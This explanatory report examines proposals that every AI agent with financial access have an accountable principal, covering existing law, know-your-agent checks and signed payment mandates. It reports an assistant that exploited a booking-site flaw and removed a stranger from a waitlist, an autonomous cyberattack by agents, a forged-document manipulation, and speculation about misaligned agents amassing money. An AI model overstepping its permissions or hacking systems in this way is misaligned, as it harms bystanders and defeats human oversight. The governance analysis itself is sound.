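# Requiring every AI agent with access to money to have an accountable human or legal principal

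## What would the rule require, and why attach it to money?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or sending payments, without a person approving each step. Now that agents can buy things, some economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers are weighing a rule that no agent may hold, move or commit money unless an identified human or firm answers for what it does. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a similar rule, under which any agent that makes a contract or transaction must be registered to an identified human or entity who is legally accountable for everything the agent does. They present this as one possible approach and then discuss its difficulties.

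The rule comes in three forms. Know-your-agent checks would require a bank or shop to establish which agent is transacting, for whom, and what it is permitted to do. A registration duty would require people to enter agents in an official register before the agents may transact. Bonds and compulsory insurance would commit a third party's money to covering the principal's liability for the agent.

### A wholesaler and its purchasing agent

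A hypothetical parts wholesaler has net assets of $400,000 (what it owns minus what it owes). It runs an AI purchasing agent that reorders stock when it runs low. The agent may spend up to $5,000 per order, and it pays from a company card or from a wallet holding $50,000 in stablecoin, a crypto token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists reordering inventory among the jobs that agents already do.

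The agent's financial access is its practical power to hold, move or commit money, here through the card and the keys to the wallet. An agent that can charge the card has financial access even if nobody intended it to. Its principal is the human, firm or other legal person on whose behalf it acts and who is meant to answer for it, in this case the wholesaler. A legal person is a human or an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. As a company, the wholesaler is a legal person and can sue a supplier that sends the wrong bearings, which the purchasing agent cannot do. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, observes that agents do not yet have money, rights or liabilities, so a real legal entity stands behind each one and pays from its own account.

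Know your customer, or KYC, is the duty of banks and similar firms to establish who their customers are before and while serving them. When the wholesaler opened its account, the bank had to check that the company existed and find out who owned it. Regulators require these checks to try to prevent money laundering, according to The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026). A gatekeeper is any bank, card network, exchange, stablecoin issuer or platform that can refuse a transaction and that the law can oblige to check who is behind it. The bank that issued the wholesaler's card is a gatekeeper, since it can decline a charge.

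### How much agents already spend

Visa distinguishes two kinds of agent spending, which correspond to the card and the wallet. In the first, an agent shops for a person, the amounts are similar to ordinary online purchases, and cards handle them well. In the second, one program pays another for data or computing power, usually well under a dollar at a time. Stablecoins suit these payments better because a fixed card fee would be more than the purchase price.

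The largest recent figures for shopping come from Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Meta told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, a quarter of them used it daily, and shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits. Meta's own figures are the only source here, and they don't include total spending or how often the user approved a purchase at the last step, which separates an agent with financial access from one that only helps the user shop.

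Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in early September that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet give agents control of payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) reports that on an earnings call seven weeks later, the company described agent transactions between businesses as promising and AI-driven commerce as still low. Much of what is reported as agent commerce is shopping in which people use AI but keep control of payment. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year, but that figure counts people who clicked a link in an AI tool, not agents that paid.

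Agents make a very large number of stablecoin payments, mostly for tiny sums. Most of the evidence concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of a web request. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, one of the blockchains that carry such payments. The cumulative total rose from roughly 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

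Agents seem to have made only a small share of these payments by value. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, starts from about $52.7 million that x402 services had settled on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like payments by agents. The range is wide because an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge's tests treat an address that always pays the same price as a script, and he concedes that this may miss agents built for a single purpose.

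Forecasts are far higher than the spending documented so far. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030, though "orchestrate" may include a good deal of shopping in which a human still pays. For now, the argument for the rule has to rest more on how fast agents are being adopted and what they could do with money than on how much they have demonstrably spent.

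### Identified, liable and able to pay

A principal that "answers for" an agent must meet three requirements. It must be identified, so that an injured party or a court can find out who it is. It must be liable, so that the law obliges it to make good the harm. And it must be able to pay, so it, or someone standing behind it, must have assets that a court can reach. People who discuss the rule often treat these as a single requirement, and the wholesaler's case shows why that is a mistake.

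Suppose a forged stock report misleads the purchasing agent into ordering parts cut to a specification no customer uses, with payment due on delivery. The $5,000 limit caps each order but not the number of orders. Eighty such orders would commit $400,000, as much as the company is worth. The suppliers cannot sell the parts to anyone else, and they want to be paid.

In the first version of the story, the suppliers know who the buyer is and the buyer has the funds, but the suppliers may still lose. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal regimes hold people liable for events they could not foresee or had no power to avoid, and that a principal ordinarily answers only for what its agent did within its actual or apparent authority. Whether a court would apply those limits to the wholesaler depends on present liability law, but the possibility shows that having a principal's name on record does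 not by itself make the principal liable for the debt.

If the agent places its orders with a deposit from the stablecoin wallet and gives no company name, the suppliers have only a wallet address, even if the law is clear that whoever runs the agent owes the balance. Hodge notes that x402 was not built to show who is responsible for a payment, and that public registries let people declare that an agent's address is theirs, but this is voluntary and most participants don't do it. The $50,000 in the wallet may be visible to anyone who looks at the blockchain, and it would cover several of the orders. But it is of little use to a supplier that has no identified and liable principal to sue.

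In the last version, the suppliers know the wholesaler and a court holds it liable, but the agent has placed 160 orders instead of 80. The debt is $800,000, and the suppliers can recover at most half of it. In the extreme case, the company has no assets at all. Birch writes that if the chain of authority behind an agent's credential begins with a shell company, the credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Strictly speaking, it is about somebody, since the company exists and can lose in court, but the company cannot pay what it owes.

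Current proposals cover the three demands unevenly. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) set out a design from a workshop of 25 specialists held that August, in which a registry meets the demand for identification by tying each agent to an identifier that leads back to a "responsible legal person". For liability they rely mainly on existing law, including tort and the treatment of corporations, and they do not require the principal to hold any assets. Hadfield and Koh discuss assets only for the alternative in which the agent itself becomes a legal person. They say such an agent would need property in its own name that a court could seize. A human or corporate principal might also have nothing to seize, and it is hard to see why an accountability rule should take that problem less seriously.

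### Why money is the point of control

Lawmakers could demand a principal at other points. Hadfield and colleagues would have agents supply more information before any high-risk step, such as renting AI chips or synthesizing biological materials, as well as opening bank accounts. The advantage of attaching the rule to money is that an agent needs money before it can take most of the other steps. To keep running, it needs computing power, which it generally has to buy. In the current practice Grigera Naón describes, a developer puts stablecoins in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends them, without approval for each purchase, on live web data, code checks or help from a more capable model. An agent could also hire people this way for physical work, a signature or an in-person visit. A check on the agent's funds therefore covers all these purchases, including ones that no regulator thought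 to list.

The other reason to attach the rule to money is that the checkpoints already exist. Banks and card networks check who their customers are, and they can decline a payment or freeze an account as part of their ordinary business. A law on agents could extend the duty to identify customers without creating a new inspectorate. The industry has begun to move in this direction for its own reasons. Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a conference in September 2026 that financial firms will have to ask who owns each agent and who authorised it. Gordon reports that an affiliated company, Ant International, had just started work with Visa and Mastercard on a shared framework for recognising trusted agents.

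Neither reason is conclusive. An agent can do serious damage without spending money, for example by breaking into a computer system. Hadfield and colleagues themselves open with a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Existing payment controls also fit agents badly in one respect. They flag large sums or rely on a human decision that a reviewer can delay, but Hodge explains that machine payments fall below nearly every value threshold and are so numerous that they exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments.

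After an honest mistake, it is usually clear whose agent was involved, and the dispute is over who bears the loss. Visa lists the candidates when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious instruction diverts its spending: the user who delegated the job, the model's developer, the platform on which the agent ran, and the seller. Under the rule, the injured party would go to the principal first. In a fraud, the principal is the wrongdoer and wants above all to stay unknown, so the useful part of the rule is the refusal to serve an agent with no named principal.

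A misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, is the hardest of these cases and the one that most concerns AI safety researchers. Hadfield and Koh argue that developers cannot fully specify what an AI system should aim at, just as contracts cannot cover every contingency, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves nearly everything unspecified. Money helps with almost any goal, intended or not, so Hadfield and colleagues worry that malicious people will set agents to amass it, and that rogue agents may one day do so of their own accord, too quickly for regulators to keep up. They add that the payment protocols now in development standardise how agents pay but do not address this accumulation.

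Such an agent has no property of its own to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it. The rule has to influence the humans and firms around it instead. A principal who will have to pay has reason to set spending limits, watch the account and switch the agent off. If the principal has lost control, only the gatekeepers can still help, and they need to know which payments to stop.

A 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes, summarised by Hadfield and Koh, gives some idea of the stakes. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. When the market cannot reliably tell ordinary machines from mutants that more than replace themselves, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. The model is highly stylised, and the rule would not solve the problem it describes, because a seller could use a register to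 find out who is accountable for a machine but not what the machine will do.

Hadfield and colleagues favour limits on agents' access to payment systems, but warn that overly strict limits may push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no real barrier to entry, no identity layer, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment. They consider extending KYC across the economy onerous and hard to apply evenly, and suggest that developers might start by training their agents to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human explicitly instructs them. The wholesaler's agent makes its card purchases through a bank that knows the company, but if it controls the keys to its wallet directly, the $50,000 there may reach a seller without passing through any firm that does.

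## Who answers today for what an AI agent does with money?

Part of the proposed rule is already law. If a company's software orders goods, the company generally has to pay for them, and a bank that opens an account has to know whose account it is. A new rule would add most where these rules don't apply. They are less likely to cover a stranger whom the agent harms than a supplier who has a contract with the agent's principal.

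### Contracts that no human read

A contract requires agreement, and software raised doubts about whether two parties could agree when no human on one side had looked at the terms. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted, addressed this long before today's AI agents existed. Minnesota passed its version of section 14 in 2000. Under that section, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), "electronic agents of the parties" may form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms they reached. A program may also contract with a human, for example when the human takes a step that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* has the same wording.

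Section 14 has no rule for deciding whose act an order is. The phrase "electronic agents of the parties" assumes that each program already acts for someone. The law that would otherwise govern the contract determines its terms.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) gives a fuller answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a state enacts it. It covers any computer system that can act without a human having to review each step, including systems that may give different outputs for the same input, as AI models do.

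Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance how to attribute a system's acts. If they have not, an act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the act, for example by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing at the time, and cannot disown the act merely because the outcome was unexpected. The wholesaler deployed its purchasing agent, set the spending limit and receives the stock, so it would be hard to attribute the agent's purchases to anyone else.

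The guide describes attribution as identifying the person "behind" an output. This does not establish liability, and is ordinarily a preliminary step before a court applies other rules on who owes what. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on what the user of a system should be taken to have known or intended, but left that to judges.

Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an agent's act if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. A supplier who receives an order for 50,000 bearings from a customer who always buys 50 could hardly insist on it. The guide says the article also covers interference by outsiders, so it could apply to the forged stock report that misled the wholesaler's agent in the earlier example. But the suppliers had no reason to suspect anything,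 so the wholesaler would still owe them the money.

Businesses that regularly trade through agents can settle these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the clauses.

The case that lawyers cite most often on this subject is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. According to the decision, the site's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, but airline employees later told Moffatt that the company did not allow this. The law firm Lerners reports that Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents or representatives,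 including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it found "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given Moffatt false information and he had lost money by relying on it.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, about software that gave information and could not spend money. The decision rests on the airline's carelessness, so it does not establish that a firm must honour every deal its software makes. But the tribunal's reason for rejecting the argument that the software was a separate entity would apply equally to an AI agent that makes purchases.

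### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as an employee who buys for a company. *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that *apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led a reasonable customer to believe the agent may do. Suppose the wholesaler employs a human buyer and tells her to spend no more than $5,000 per order. If it introduces her to suppliers as its head of purchasing and never mentions the limit, a supplier can probably hold the wholesaler to an $8,000 order. If the supplier knew about the limit, the wholesaler can refuse to pay.

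Because of this last result, Hadfield and Koh doubt that a principal would answer for everything its agent does. When the buyer is human, the supplier may still have a claim against her for exceeding her authority. An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so if the principal is not liable, the supplier has nobody to pursue. Hadfield and Koh add that the limits of an agent's authority are becoming harder to determine, because users give agents increasingly general instructions and may lack a reliable technical way to limit what the agents do. They expect lawmakers will have to write new rules on liability and agency.

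A principal can also lose the protection by its own conduct. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cites the doctrine of *ratification*, under which a principal that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the wholesaler discovers an excessive order and sells the parts anyway, it will have trouble arguing that the agent had no authority to buy them.

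Strictly speaking, though, an AI agent is not an agent under agency law. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, as saying that a computer is not an agent "because it is not a person". A child whose parent has allowed her to use the internet can bind the parent to an online purchase, but the computer she uses has no comparable status. Seng and Tan would treat software as an instrument, so whatever it does counts as an act of the person using it.

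The choice between these two approaches matters to the supplier. If a court treats the purchasing agent as an instrument, the wholesaler cannot argue that the agent lacked authority and would have to show a mistake of the kind that lets a party out of a contract. If the court borrows the rules on human agents, the wholesaler can argue lack of authority. That defence developed for cases in which the supplier might still recover from the human agent, which is not possible with an AI agent. The instrument approach therefore seems fairer, but courts have not settled the matter.

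It may also be unclear whose tool an AI agent is. According to the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built a product on it and the user all shape what it does. The paper concludes that only the service provider could plausibly act as the user's legal agent, but providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and require arbitration. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as a legal agent of the employers using it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sees the ruling as a sign that vendors may share liability with the businesses that deploy their tools.

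### Harm to strangers

Contract and agency law help people who deal with the agent, but anyone who never dealt with it has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported an Australian example in which a man it called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to book his gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it removed a stranger from the list. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that this moved Andrew from fourth to third, and that the assistant could not undo the removal when he told it to.

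The story depends heavily on Andrew's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age describes considerable public scepticism. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day. The stranger stood to lose only a place in a class, but an agent with access to money could harm a stranger in much the same way, for instance by cancelling a rival buyer's order to get the last of the stock.

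Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted in The Next Web, said that "only a legal person can be liable at law". The software therefore can't be liable, but Andrew, the gym, OpenClaw's developers or the company behind the AI model could be. The Australian law firm Mallesons says that organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do, but Andrew was a private individual using a free tool.

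An employer ordinarily pays for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This doctrine, called *vicarious liability*, does not fit Andrew's case. Mackey explains in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, written with the law firm Clifford Chance, that a human must be primarily responsible for the harm before responsibility can pass to the employer. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so there is no responsibility to pass to Andrew. Treating the assistant as his instrument would make the cancellation his act, but a court would still ask whether he was at fault.

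Under the law of *negligence*, the stranger would have to show that Andrew failed to take reasonable care and that somebody in his position could have foreseen this kind of harm. Andrew did not tell the assistant to remove anyone, but a person who asks to move up a queue can expect somebody else to move down. The directorate's notice, ASD (2026), warns that agents may take shortcuts that conflict with the user's intention. It advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve their actions when other users may be affected. Every such warning makes it harder for the next user to call this behaviour unforeseeable. The gap that Hadfield and Koh describe should therefore narrow for familiar kinds of misbehaviour, though it will remain for new ones.

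Under *strict liability*, a claimant would not need to prove carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a dispute over whether companies should bear strict liability for their agents or pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, and nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable practice. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

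Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more optimistic about proving fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. That inference is easy because everyone knows a careful driver stops at a red light. It is much harder to infer fault from a purchase that turns out badly, since a careful human buyer might have made the same one.

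*Product liability* is the main existing form of strict liability that could apply to AI agents. It makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product regardless of fault. Mackey notes that the European Union has extended its rules to software, including AI systems. The revised directive, which takes effect in December 2026, covers injury to people, damage to their property and loss of their data, but not a company's loss from a bad purchase. American courts also generally refuse to award product liability damages for purely financial loss. Mackey also points out that an agent may cause harm without being defective. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it after industry groups objected to the burden.

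Hadfield and Koh would not expect strict product liability to close the gap, even where it applies. They note that such regimes tend to develop exceptions for consumer behaviour the producer could not foresee and for outside causes beyond its control. Either exception might apply when an agent reads a forged document on an unfamiliar website.

### What the bank has to know

Banks have duties that apply before anything goes wrong. In the United States, a bank must collect a customer's name, address, identification number and, if the customer is a human, date of birth before opening an account. It must also take reasonable steps to verify the customer's identity. Separate rules cover beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company. None of these rules require the bank to record that software will operate the account. The wholesaler could give its card details to a purchasing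 agent the day after opening the account, and the bank's file would still be complete and correct.

If an injured supplier obtains a court order, the bank can say whose account a payment came from. It may be unable to say whether a human or an agent sent the payment, which agent sent it if the wholesaler runs ten on one card, or what the wholesaler had allowed that agent to buy. A know-your-agent check would be meant to supply this information.

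Banks have had difficulty recording even what their own agents may do. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe using AI agents to automate identity checks for a consumer credit product. The access system was designed for employees with defined jobs, and had no procedure for giving a program only the permissions its task required. The agents ended up on service accounts with far wider permissions, and reviewers found access rights that no job description justified. Guda and colleagues add that American bank regulators left agentic AI out of their revised guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 because they considered it too new and fast-changing. That guidance covers the models banks themselves use, so it would hardly have applied to a customer's purchasing agent anyway.

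Knowing who the customer is also does not determine who bears the loss from a bad payment. The National Law Review lists liability for an agent's unauthorised purchase as an open legal question. It also reports that the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, met in late 2025 to identify the consumer-protection problems.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold the people and companies behind software to objective standards such as reasonable care, because software has no intentions for a court to examine. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (2025) likewise argue that humans are responsible for what AI agents do and that the agents don't need legal personhood. On this view, courts should apply existing law to the humans involved.

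Seng and Tan reached a similar conclusion in 2021, partly because they considered electronic agents to have no true autonomy. That premise is less convincing now, but treating agents as instruments does not depend on it. UNCITRAL's drafters, who had modern AI in mind, also treated automated systems as tools without a will of their own.

Legal developments in 2026 mostly favour this side. Since 1 January, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute removes one defence without creating strict liability.

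The most prominent ruling came in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops through users' Amazon accounts. In March a district court sided with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the decision suggested that an agent's breach of a website's terms could support claims under federal and Californian anti-hacking statutes. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction and sent the case back. The consultant Alex Goryachev notes that this ruling is not final and binds only the federal district courts in that circuit. The appeals court regarded the agent as a "tool, not a person" under the federal statute, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) concludes that anti-hacking claims will be harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's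 own account and device, though retailers can still sue in contract and tort. The case concerns access to a website rather than an unpaid bill, but the court focused on the people using the agent rather than on the software.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is less confident in the traditional tools of agency law and economics: incentives, monitoring and punishment for breaches. He argues that these may fail with software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no supervisor can follow. He asks, for instance, whether an agent told to make $1 million may use any platform, how often it must report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. The user has probably not considered these questions, so a court that looks for what the user authorised may find no answer. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign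 liability for them.

The first side has the better argument in contract, where a party owes what it agreed to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. The second side has a point in tort, because negligence law leaves the loss with the victim when a careful principal's agent does something that nobody foresaw or directed. Some would call that a gap, though the law has long treated unforeseeable accidents this way. Whether it is one depends on whether the person who benefits from an agent should also bear the losses from its accidents. Under the proposed rule, the stranger in the gym case would learn Andrew's name but could still lose in court, unless lawmakers also made principals strictly liable.

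### One order for $30,000

Suppose the wholesaler's agent misjudges demand and orders $30,000 of bearings from a regular supplier in a single order, charging the company card. The $5,000 limit was in the agent's instructions but not set on the card, so the payment goes through. The wholesaler refuses delivery and demands a refund.

Under contract law, the wholesaler most likely has to pay. Under UETA, the order can be valid even though no human saw it, and in a state that had enacted the UNCITRAL model law, the order would count as the wholesaler's own. Article 8 of the model law might help the wholesaler if every earlier order had been below $5,000, since the supplier might then have been expected to notice that something was wrong. But the wholesaler must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase, which would be hard because it gave the software a card without a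 matching cap.

If a court applied agency rules by analogy, the result would depend on whether the supplier had been told of the agent's spending limit. The agent had no actual authority to spend $30,000. A supplier who didn't know about the limit could argue that the wholesaler let the agent order routinely on its account, which led the supplier to believe that larger orders were acceptable too. A supplier who had the limit in writing would have to take back the bearings and refund the money, unless the wholesaler had already started selling the bearings.

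The supplier doesn't need a tort claim. The wholesaler might bring one against the company that provided the agent, but it would probably recover little. It would have to prove negligence, and the provider would reply that the wholesaler could have set a spending limit on the card. A product-liability claim is unpromising because the loss is purely financial, and the provider's terms of service may limit what it owes.

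The bank has met its duty to identify its customer, and that duty does not require it to cover losses on the customer's purchases. The wholesaler would also struggle to claim that a stranger made the charge, because it gave the agent the card.

A rule requiring a named principal would change none of these results, because the supplier already knows the wholesaler and the wholesaler can afford the loss. The rule could matter if the agent had instead paid $30,000 from the stablecoin wallet to another AI agent it found online, and the bearings never came. The selling agent would also have needed an identified principal, and the wholesaler could then sue that principal.

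## How does a know-your-agent check work, and what does it prove?

When the wholesaler's agent considers paying a selling agent it found online, it has about a second to find out who is accountable for that agent. A know-your-agent (KYA) check would supply that information, along with the limits of the selling agent's permission, in a form that software can verify.

### One order for bearings

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to charge $3,200 to the company card for 400 bearings. *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, covers most of what happens next. Its examples involve people shopping for themselves, but Mastercard also lists automated replenishment as a use, and that is what the wholesaler's agent is doing.

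Every step depends on public-key signatures. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message.

The chain starts with the principal, the wholesaler, whose identity the bank checked when it opened the account. A credential provider, which could be the bank that issued the card, now signs a digital credential that ties the cardholder to a public key on a company device. The credential contains an email address, the last four digits of the card number and the name of the card scheme, and it lasts about a year. The agent gets its own key pair.

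The purchasing manager then uses the company device to sign a delegation credential, a record that a named principal has given an agent a stated, limited and revocable authority. Mastercard calls the signed terms inside it mandates. In this example, they allow purchases of up to $5,000 each from three named suppliers, and they include the agent's public key so that only a program with the matching private key can use them. A delegation like this lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. If the manager wanted to approve each order herself, she would sign the final price and basket instead, and her approval would expire after about 15 minutes.

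When stock runs low, the agent fills a basket and signs two short statements, each valid for about five minutes. One gives the card network the final payment details and the other gives the supplier the final order. Both contain the same code, computed from the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

The supplier must also decide whether to deal with this agent. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes how Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites, can do this for the supplier. Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in a directory that Visa or Mastercard maintains. It confirms that the request is recent and that a one-time number in it has not appeared before, which stops anyone from resending a copy of an earlier request. It reads a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, then verifies the signature.

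The verifier next checks the agent's limits. It traces the signatures from the agent to the manager's device and then to the credential provider, and compares the order with the mandate. An order for $3,200 from a named supplier passes, while one for $5,400 fails because it exceeds the limit. Mastercard tells merchants to test that their systems reject purchases outside the permitted scope.

A signature stays mathematically valid after the manager cancels the delegation, so someone also has to check that she hasn't cancelled it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes one proposal, a shared service that would track each mandate's status for everyone involved in a payment. Without such a service, the wholesaler has to rely largely on the mandate expiring after 30 days, and the software can place dozens of orders in an afternoon. A monthly spending cap works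 only if the card network or someone else keeps a running total, because each supplier sees only its own orders.

Last, the parties keep a record. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a similar system that Google launched, the purchase ends with one receipt for the order and one for the payment. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes these receipts as the evidence either side can produce in a dispute.

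Signed mandates are an improvement because outsiders can enforce the limits in them. In the earlier example, the $30,000 charge went through because the $5,000 limit existed only in the agent's instructions. It would have failed under a signed mandate. A mandate might also change the legal position, because a supplier who has seen the buyer's limit can hardly argue that the agent appeared free to exceed it. But Verifiable Intent shows each party only what is relevant to its role. If the card network sees the limit and the supplier doesn't, a supplier selling on credit could still say it didn't know about it.

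The check is weaker on what the agent buys. Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but details such as brand and size are included only for context. If a forged stock report led the agent to order bearings in a useless size from an approved supplier at an acceptable price, the order could pass every step.

### Why the rules are fixed

Davidovic and Tourpe's April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, explains why the gate consists of ordinary rules rather than another AI model. A payment system has to apply its rules identically every time, partly because many payments are hard or impossible to reverse, but an AI model may respond differently to the same instruction given twice. The views in the note are Davidovic and Tourpe's own.

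Davidovic and Tourpe propose separating the work into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what its user wants, compares sellers and prepares a payment. In the second, software with fixed rules accepts or rejects that payment, using mandates, identity checks and sanctions screening. The third layer settles whatever the second has approved, without reinterpreting it. Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems work this way. They intend it to confine unpredictable decisions to the stage before any money moves.

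Davidovic and Tourpe also point out that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. The purchasing manager signed a general permission, perhaps two weeks earlier, but she never gave an instruction to buy these 400 bearings. The AI agent chose the rest. Contract law would probably still attribute the order to the wholesaler, but whether the account holder authorised a particular transfer is a separate question under payment law. Davidovic and Tourpe think lawmakers need a broader concept of authorisation, based on mandates with verifiable limits and good records.

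Practitioners have reached much the same view. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a June meeting, records the concern that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Participants disagreed about how much this matters. Several saw agent payments as a further step in a long development, and pointed out that the law had already accommodated automated trading in capital markets.

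### From a research proposal to the card networks

The idea of giving AI agents identifiers is older than the payment schemes. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information like safety certifications, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident. They thought identifiers were most justified where a system could have large effects, such as in financial transactions.

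*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes a way to check an agent's authority. Many websites use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to let one program act on a user's account at another service. Goswami argues that OAuth assumes the program will behave predictably, whereas an AI agent may make thousands of requests an hour and can end up with wider privileges than anyone intended. In his design, each action carries proof of what the user wanted. The agent's identity is a checksum, a short code computed from its prompt, tools and configuration, so changing any of them changes the identity. When one agent passes a task to another, a further signed statement shows which agent may carry it out.

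The card networks built narrower checks that merchants could adopt quickly. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents" by their signatures. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same method, and Lohe and Allen report that American Express plans to do so too. In both live schemes, the developer registers the agent and the network publishes the agent's key. A merchant that trusts the signature is therefore trusting the network's judgement of the agent. The network can separately link the purchase to a cardholder.

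AP2 and Verifiable Intent record the user's permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* links a mandate for what the user is buying to one for the payment. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Fourez is chief digital officer of Mastercard, which intends to build the system into Agent Pay. According to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog (2026), the companies behind both designs contributed them in May to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

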